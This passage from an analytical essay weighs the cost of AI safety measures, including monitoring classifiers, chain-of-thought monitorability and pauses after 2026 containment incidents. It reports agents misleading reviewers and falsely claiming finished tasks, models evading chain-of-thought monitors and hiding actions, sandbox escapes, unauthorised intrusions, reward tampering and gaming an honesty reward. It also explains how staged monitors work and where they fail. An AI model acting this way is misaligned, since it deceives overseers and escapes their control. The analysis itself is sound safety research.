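The main study doesn't establish that the fixes didn't reduce capability. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a method that lowered the score by three points would usually pass. They acknowledge that the methods could have harmed unmeasured abilities, and that they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

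They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and studying those would take many long and expensive runs. The agents also needed monitoring, which found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating involved re-running an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the study's reported best methods came from a cheating attempt.

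### Cheap research and expensive checking

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most detailed reply to the AI-labour argument. It assumes that the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything. It argues that the plan to automate alignment research can still fail, because important parts of that research have no clear standard of success and people make systematic errors in judging them. One such task is deciding how much a test on a weak model reveals about a strong one.

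Combining evidence can also go wrong when someone treats papers as independent even though they share an assumption. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, then reads ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same unproven assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability of scheming is 33%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this mistake to be more common when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share its training and blind spots.

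The paper gives several reasons why reviewers will find AI errors harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Current models already misreport difficult work, and the paper cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. People can catch such false claims fairly easily, but a misjudgement about whether an experiment is relevant is much harder to spot.

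Leike gives a partial answer in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks that many areas of alignment research can be measured, and that AI researchers can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. Developers also need only a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one, whose work people can still check, and it can then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. A reader replied that research requires judgement throughout, not just in a few separate tasks. An AI researcher makes dozens of small choices in writing one program, such as what to plot and which results to mention, and people don't have time to check them all. Repeating an experiment with the same model also won't remove an error that every copy shares.

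AI labour will probably make measurable safety work much cheaper, but its effect on the total cost of safety depends on how much of the remaining work is checking that people have to do themselves. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, an automated programme could also cost very little and produce reassuring results because nobody had found its mistakes. The low cost would then suggest that the developer had spent less than safety required.

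### How the required tax might change with capability

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) and a companion post describe these possibilities by treating the required safety tax as a function of capability. If C is the total investment in capability so far and S(C) is the total safety investment needed to keep the risk acceptable at that level, then the safety tax function is τ(C) = S(C)/C.

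Some problems need solving only once. After engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use the same solution in much larger buildings. In such cases, S stops growing and the tax falls towards zero as C increases. Other problems, such as computer security, are ongoing, and S keeps growing because each new kind of system brings new ways to attack it. Many problems are a mixture of both.

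The evidence on alignment's costs seems mixed so far. Feedback training removed most of the measured performance tax from large chat assistants, and developers have made safety filters cheaper to run. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists several 2025 papers that found new conflicts between safety and ability in reasoning models. The DirectRefusal result suggests that crude training methods may explain some of these conflicts.

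Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the function's peak matters most for whether developers and governments can keep safety investment high enough. A peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to manage, while one requiring a thousand times as much investment in safety as in capability would take extraordinary cooperation. A peak is also harder to handle if it arrives suddenly or lasts a long time. Competition makes the final level important too, since companies have to sustain it.

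Two hypothetical functions give the safety investment needed as a fraction, τ, of capability investment, C. Investment is in arbitrary units, and C is 100 so far. In the first function, τ is always 1%. In the second, τ is 1% until C reaches 1,000, when people can no longer judge the systems' work and developers have to spend another 500 units on finding a replacement for human judgement. For C ≥ 1,000, the second function is therefore τ(C) = 0.01 + 500/C.

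| Capability investment so far | Required tax, first function | Required tax, second function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 (today) | 1% | 1% |
| 900 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.5% |

Past measurements, and even a perfect measurement today, would give 1% whether the optimist is right that the alignment tax will stay at 1% or the pessimist is right that it will rise to 51%. Even a long, flat trend wouldn't show which of them is right until capability investment had grown tenfold. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* raised a similar possibility, that the alignment tax might be negative only temporarily.

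The sudden jump makes the example clearer, but a real function would probably rise more gradually. People are likely to lose the ability to judge AI work in some fields before others, which would give developers some warning. How useful that was would depend on how quickly capabilities were advancing and whether anyone was measuring the right thing.

Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. He thinks systems around human level would find it hard to gather enough power to threaten humanity. By the time systems are far beyond human level, researchers and earlier AI systems should have developed good methods for aligning them. In between, AI may speed up capability research more than safety research because capability is easier to measure, which would raise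 the required tax. The slow tests that Chen and colleagues worry about would have that effect. Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture, and no data yet confirm it.

### Observations that could separate the forecasts

Repeating the usual benchmarks on each new model would help little unless researchers also held the level of safety constant. Otherwise, a flat alignment tax could mean either that the tax for the same level of safety had stayed low or that developers had accepted more risk. Researchers would learn more by measuring the tax of keeping the rate of serious failures below a fixed limit as models become more capable.

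Researchers can also simulate the loss of human judgement today. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that are hard for them to evaluate but easy for experts, and testing methods that might help them judge as well as the experts do. The experts' answers show whether a method works. If the compute and time needed rose steeply as the gap in expertise widened, that would be evidence for something like the second function. If they stayed flat, the first would look more likely.

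They also propose having one team tell an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team uses AI help to find them. This would show how many errors go undetected at a given level of effort. Measuring how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research at the same company would also be useful, since a widening difference would suggest that the required tax was rising.

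### Who holds which view

Some researchers now think existing alignment methods are enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

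Garriga-Alonso explained his view in a reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment. He argues that each aligned model can help align the next, slightly more capable one, and that developers can learn from failures because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. Hubinger agrees that current models are "pretty well aligned" and that this plan could work. His main worry is that a misaligned model that helped build its successor could pass on its own goals and leave the takeover to a more capable system.

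They also disagree about whether the gap between successive models is growing. Hubinger says it is, because progress is exponential, so each model will find the next one harder to supervise. Another reader objected that this depends on how capability is measured. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but scores on Epoch AI's index of overall capability have risen roughly in a straight line. Neither measures how hard it is for one model to supervise another, which is what matters for the cost.

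The people Transformer interviewed or quoted mostly hold intermediate positions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, says that basic methods for supervising more capable systems have worked better than he expected, but that much will start to break down once models far exceed human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

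There is less evidence about what alignment researchers think as a group. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. As one commenter noted, the statement is so extreme that a researcher could reject it and still expect a large tax.

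Most of these opinions are about how likely a catastrophe is, not how much safety will cost. Someone could be optimistic because they expect alignment to be cheap, or because they expect companies to spend heavily on it. Transformer also quotes Greenblatt's writing, in which he argues that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try and estimates that it could fall to 7% with international coordination and large investments in safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" and won't do so without regulation.

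## Measured costs of classifiers and of readable reasoning

Few of these forecasts use measurements of what safeguards cost to run, although developers have published some. Anthropic has measured the compute used by classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons, and within about a year it reduced that compute from roughly 24% of what the guarded model uses to roughly 1%. OpenAI has studied what a developer gives up by choosing a model whose written reasoning a monitor can follow. This tradeoff is harder to reduce through engineering because it depends on which model the developer runs, and OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

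### Anthropic's first classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case permitted and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two that Anthropic placed around Claude to block detailed help with weapons of mass destruction. One checks the user's message, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier updates its estimate of how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Anthropic trained both on conversations that a language model wrote from lists of permitted and forbidden topics.

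The paper's best-known results come from two versions of the classifiers. Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an estimated 4,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a product unusable.

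Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute, with classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and rules that covered only chemical weapons. This is the version that added 23.7% compute and 0.38 percentage points of refusals. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone, but human testers did not attack it. When Anthropic used the same method with the prototype's rules, the system wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic.

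Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% by counting the tokens in 1,000 real exchanges and multiplying them by what Anthropic charged customers for each model. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so reading users' input accounts for about 97% of the classifiers' cost. The percentage would be higher if the same classifiers guarded a cheaper model.

The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, which is too few for a precise estimate. The average also doesn't show which users are refused more often. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, which fits Yoon and colleagues' results on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

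To develop the classifiers, Anthropic also paid outside testers $95,000 in rewards, and its researchers wrote the rules, generated the training data and tuned the thresholds. Most of this is a fixed cost, so it matters less as usage grows.

### How the overhead fell to about 1%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor to the old classifiers adds roughly 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the intermediate steps and compares each version's compute with the old classifiers'.

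| System | Compute (old classifiers = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, large one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, large classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

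Anthropic first switched to a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the system's cost rose by 50%.

Anthropic next put a smaller classifier, which cost about a third as much to run, in front of the large one. The smaller classifier read every exchange and passed on only the suspicious ones, about 10%. A flag at this stage leads to a second check, not a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold and use a weaker model. The cost fell by a factor of 5.4, but only part of that came from having two stages. Newer models and better software had already cut the large classifier's cost by a factor of about three.

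The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text's meaning. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Anthropic averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off the probe.

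The probe adds little computation because the guarded model has already done most of what is needed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads all of the model's layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted combination of the probe's score and the classifier's. The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

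Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic blog post, give the general formula for a staged system. If screening costs c₁ per exchange, the full check costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the full check, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + f × c₂.

The fraction f of exchanges passed to the large classifier counts only harmless exchanges, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible share of traffic. The true compute figures are confidential, so the post uses illustrative values: 0.1% of the guarded model's compute for a probe and 25% for a large classifier. If a probe checks every exchange first and passes on 5.5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the large classifier on every exchange.

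The formula also accounts for the last step in the table. When Anthropic used a small classifier for screening, the classifier made up 21.4 of the 27.8 units of total cost, or about 77%. The other 6.4 units came from running the full check on about 10% of exchanges. If the probe adds almost nothing and the share passed on falls from 10% to 5.5%, the total becomes 6.4 × 0.55, or 3.5 units, which matches the published figure. Most of the saving in this step therefore came from reusing computation that Claude had already done.

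### Which baseline each figure uses

The drop from 23.7% to 1% can't be read as a 24-fold reduction because the two percentages have different baselines. The 23.7% is a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 1% is what the new system would add to the cost of traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a larger and more expensive model, so the same classifier would be a smaller share of the cost. In its month-long trial, the system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the share would presumably be higher.

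Comparing the classifiers with each other avoids this problem. The fall from 100 to 3.5 is a 29-fold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues' headline figure of 40 compares the final system with the more compute-intensive classifier that read question and answer together. "More than twentyfold" fairly summarizes the reduction, though some of it came from newer models.

Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement. The first number comes from the chemical-weapons test on 5,000 conversations, and the second comes from a month of traffic in December 2025, on a newer model and with wider rules. In the 2026 comparison, the old classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic, so the reduction is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than either of the intermediate versions.

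The lower costs do not appear to have come from weaker protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old system's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four. The improvement could be due to chance, but protection is unlikely to have become much worse. The comparison therefore comes close to measuring cost at a constant level of safety, and it supports the optimistic view of future safety costs.

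In the formula, the overhead rises with f, the share of exchanges passed on. That share is low because few of Claude's users ask about anything that resembles weapons work. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a company whose customers were mostly virologists would have a much higher f. With the illustrative figures above, passing on half of all exchanges would raise the overhead to 12.6%. Agents that do security research or AI development could cause the same problem, because their ordinary work looks much like what the monitor is meant to catch.

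The full check also can't catch what the probe misses, because it never runs on exchanges that the probe has cleared. The probe needs good training examples. Anthropic could write down which chemistry it wanted to block and generate thousands of examples. Developers have far fewer examples of a capable model hiding its goals, and they can't be sure that artificial examples resemble real ones. To catch that behaviour, they rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning.

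### OpenAI's monitorability study

The steps a reasoning model writes out are called its chain of thought. A monitor that reads them can sometimes detect cheating that is not visible in the final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations across 24 environments to measure how well this works.

Some of the evaluations change a detail of the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Others cover behaviour that researchers can verify separately, such as cheating on a programming task.

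The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 81%, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they had only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also gave a monitor more compute, and the monitor's accuracy rose faster when it could read the reasoning. Without readable reasoning, a developer would therefore need more compute to reach the same detection rate, if it could reach that rate at all.

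To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared the models' monitorability where their average scores on three tests of those subjects were equal.

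A smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger model that reached the same score with brief reasoning, roughly as OpenAI expected. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations without appearing in the text.

The smaller model, however, needs more inference compute to reach the same score. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax, but it also uses the term for the slightly lower capability a developer accepts in exchange for better monitorability. By Leike's method, the extra compute and the lower capability are the same tax in different units.

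The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it writes. In a hypothetical case where a model with a tenth of the parameters has to write 15 times as many tokens, it uses 1.5 times as much compute, a tax of 50%. If it also writes each token three times as fast, the user waits five times as long. OpenAI's comparison leaves out elapsed time, which could matter more than compute to a customer waiting for an agent to finish a job.

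The study has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could distort the trend, and the medium-sized model departs from it. The capability tests cover the same subjects as the training, so a small model that matches a large one on competition mathematics may do much worse on unfamiliar work. The true tax would then be higher. OpenAI also warns that its evaluations may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

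Developers may be able to avoid part of this tax. In results it describes as preliminary, OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done made it easier to monitor, especially if its original reasoning was short. A developer could ask these questions only in suspicious cases, and the cost would then follow the same formula as the cost of Anthropic's classifiers.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitorability in models deliberately made harder to monitor. If this also worked on frontier models, a developer could do the extra work for monitorability once, during training, instead of on every task. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between monitorability and performance in small open models. One model became highly monitorable after training on instruction-following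 data, but its performance fell substantially.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The December study found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using, though it looked at only two training runs. Nine months later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes a finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths.

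In the December study, a developer could make a model easier to monitor by letting it reason for longer. If Astra is harder to monitor at the same output length, the monitorability tax is higher, because the developer has to let it reason for longer to reach the same level of monitorability, and even that may not be enough.

The decline shows up in OpenAI's standard evaluations. According to the system card passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI also ran adversarial tests that gave the model a reason to evade the monitor. Gizmodo quotes a finding that simply telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

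OpenAI's safety overview for Astra concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. So far, the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

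In OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved better than its predecessor but was harder to check, so the developer would have to spend more to be as confident that the good behaviour was real.

OpenAI did not expect this change so soon. Earlier in 2026, it tested whether models can control what they write in their chain of thought and concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the measure of control rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. OpenAI's conclusion was probably correct for the models it had tested, but it was a poor guide to Astra.

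It isn't clear why monitorability fell. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, so more of the computation can happen without appearing in the written reasoning. Forkast blames this design for less legible reasoning. The experts cited by Fortune (2026), however, did not claim that looping necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. They feared that rivals would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

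According to Gizmodo, OpenAI promised to deploy Astra with additional monitoring of its chain of thought. This monitoring adds overhead and relies on text that has become less informative. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, who is "deeply worried" about the trend and currently sees no good substitute. A developer could also keep using GPT-5.6 Sol for its most sensitive work, in which case the monitorability tax would be the difference in ability between Sol and Astra.

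### Architectures built for monitoring

*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, November 2026) proposes a signal that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Many large models already use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. The proposal is to train models so that dangerous abilities, such as virology and hacking, end up in labelled parts of the network. Abilities useful for scheming, such as deception and long-term strategy, would have their own labelled parts.

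A monitor would then record which parts of the model were used for each token. If a routine task made heavy use of both the virology and deception parts, the developer could investigate, remove the model's access to tools, or switch those parts off. Reading the router's choices should take much less compute than having a second language model read the reasoning, which is the method that produced OpenAI's 20% overhead.

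None of the cost claims for this design comes from testing it. Watts and Sokol list five experiments that they or others might run, mostly on small models. They hope the loss of capability will be small, partly because they put the tax of a related method, selective gradient masking, at around 6%. In their own experiment, they would ideally want a gap below 10%. Even 6% is several times Anthropic's published classifier overhead, though the design aims to detect a wider range of behaviour.

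Developers would also have to label their training data, and the model might need more parameters in total to perform as well. Dangerous abilities might also leak into unlabelled parts of the network, and the developer would then incur the tax without gaining much monitoring. Watts and Sokol discuss ways to limit leakage and expect it to be manageable, but the evidence they cite comes from small models.

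Developers may also need to decide on Watts and Sokol's modules earlier than on a classifier. Anthropic can attach a classifier to a finished model and replace it later with a better one. Watts and Sokol think developers may be able to add their modules to an existing model, but expect this to work less well than building them in from the start. A company that recognised the need late might have to train a new model or accept weaker monitoring.

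### When rivals use opaque reasoning

Anthropic's classifiers are good evidence that a developer can make a safeguard much cheaper to run when it knows what the safeguard has to detect. They are weaker evidence about the monitorability tax, which depends on the best model a developer could have used instead. That tax can rise even if the developer's own system stays the same, whereas a classifier's running cost doesn't depend on what other companies do.

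If a readable model and an opaque one need the same compute for a task, the tax is zero. If rivals then find a way to run opaque models with 30% less compute, a developer that keeps its readable model uses 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much compute as they do. Its tax is then 43%, and better monitoring software won't reduce it.

The size of the gap will depend on how much more efficient opaque reasoning turns out to be. Watts and Sokol report that many people expect opaque reasoning to win eventually, because human-readable language is unlikely to be the most compact way to reason. That is a plausible prediction rather than a measurement. The gap could also stay small enough that customers hardly notice it.

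Probes are a partial solution because they read a model's activations and work even if the model writes nothing down. A probe like Anthropic's might work on a model that reasoned silently, if its developer had suitable training examples. As Watts and Sokol point out, probes can find only what they were trained to detect and will probably struggle with dangers that nobody anticipated. They are therefore better suited to blocking known kinds of weapons chemistry than to detecting a new form of scheming.

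Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, made the competitive argument to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune quotes him as saying that even if OpenAI goes no further towards less legible reasoning, "others might". He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Under that standard, the monitorability tax would fall on every leading developer, not only the cautious ones.

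## What developers reported about monitoring, containment and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not authorised the break-in. It responded by pausing some of its training and monitoring far more of its models' work.

It published some of the costs in August. Anthropic, whose models had also entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, did the same about two weeks later. Both accounts concern agents that write and run code, which are much closer to what critics worry about than a chat assistant answering exam questions.

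### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Like Anthropic's weapons classifiers, the system starts with probes that check every token. The probes pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read, and the whole sequence of events. By late October, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers, followed by a human response.

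Anthropic's classifiers add only about 1% to compute. The formula for staged checks, c₁ + f × c₂, suggests how another system's overhead could reach 20%. If a probe uses 0.1% of the compute it watches (c₁), a 20% overhead leaves 19.9% for the later stages. They would use that much if, for example, they examined a fifth of the work (f) and used about as much compute on it as the agent had (c₂). These numbers are hypothetical, but f could plausibly be high for agents whose ordinary work resembles an attack, and c₂ could be high because an investigator may have to read hours of activity rather than one exchange.

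The 20% applies to monitored inference, not OpenAI's total compute. In August, OpenAI required the monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If that work used 30% of the company's compute, monitoring would add 6% to the total. The figure shouldn't be read as the overhead on an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, because a spokesperson said it reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

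The estimate is OpenAI's own. The overhead varies substantially between workloads, but OpenAI gave no breakdown by workload in its August statement. An average of 20% could mean 5% on half of the monitored compute and 35% on the other half.

Before July, OpenAI presumably spent less on monitoring because it monitored less. It concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on the company's released products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was not using those safeguards in the test that went wrong. Developers often reduce safeguards on purpose when testing hacking ability, because a model's refusals would hide how well it can hack. Still, a measurement of OpenAI's monitoring costs in June would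 have been low partly because the monitoring had gaps.

### How long the work stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted several kinds of work in 2026. Some of it involved training environments, which are scored, simulated tasks that a model practises on during reinforcement learning.

| Developer | Work that stopped | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | April | About a month later |
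| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | July, straight after the incident | Case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July incident | Two weeks later |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not stated | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Summer, after its own incidents | Several weeks later for most |
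| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | Case by case, with many workloads still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported that the two-week pause was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. Research also slowed outside the formal pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

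The two-week pause and the 11 days in September add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. That total may overstate the delay to OpenAI's next models, since the company stopped only some of its work, or understate it, since OpenAI held its largest run for longer. OpenAI didn't say in its August and September statements when the hold on that run began. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If the hold began that day, it lasted 39 days.

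The length of a pause also depends on the standard a company sets for itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars rather than a fixed delay. Axios added that market pressure would influence how long such efforts last. OpenAI chose to wait two weeks, and a stricter company might have waited longer.

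The September pause suggests that containment requires repeated work. Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter rules, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached the live internet, the company said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

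In Cotton-Barratt's terms, containment looks like an ongoing problem, because a better sandbox is only good enough until a model can escape it. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, and the September exercise, in which agents found the flaws, gives this some support. That could make flaws easy to find, but the company would still face a delay if it had to stop training while it made repairs.

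In October, two outside reviewers, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, said a pilot review had also found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes. If closing such gaps takes more compute, the compute overhead of adequate monitoring will exceed 20%.

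Pauses will probably disrupt more work as AI companies rely more on their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey in which the median researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. When OpenAI stopped internal use of its frontier models in September, it may have slowed many teams whose own projects posed no danger. The survey can't be used to calculate how much work was lost during the 11-day pause, because researchers could presumably fall back on older models, but the loss would have gone beyond the idle training runs.

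### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a similar mix of costs. The company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch models that try to escape. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify the training version so that the model would not learn to evade it. At the end of August, some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented these slowdowns as newly disclosed, which suggests that outsiders may not know of every pause.

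Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says it began this effort in early April, before the summer's incidents, because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a large scale. Press reports described the effort alongside the pauses, though Fortune (2026) gave the April start date. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

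If 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, that is 25 to 38 engineer-years. This estimate excludes the researchers' time and the postponed features, for which Anthropic gives no figures. But not all of the work belongs in the alignment tax, because a company would want to stop thieves from copying its models even if every model were perfectly aligned.

The April freeze on environments is also hard to classify. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of those in use, some because models could cheat on them and others because the task was broken or wrongly configured. Repairing a broken task should make training more effective as well as safer, so the benefits to training probably made up for part of the time spent that month. Anthropic may also have recovered some of the time it lost in February, when it discarded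 three days of training on Mythos Preview, because customers wouldn't have wanted the habits the model had developed. It had started writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding too many caveats to exploit a reward for honesty.

Anthropic tested what happens without this quality control by training a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The original model and several released models misbehaved less. This is fairly strong evidence that bad environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about how much checking is enough, because Anthropic deliberately chose environments with known defects, while a careless developer would train on a mixture of good and bad ones.

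### Running costs without a total

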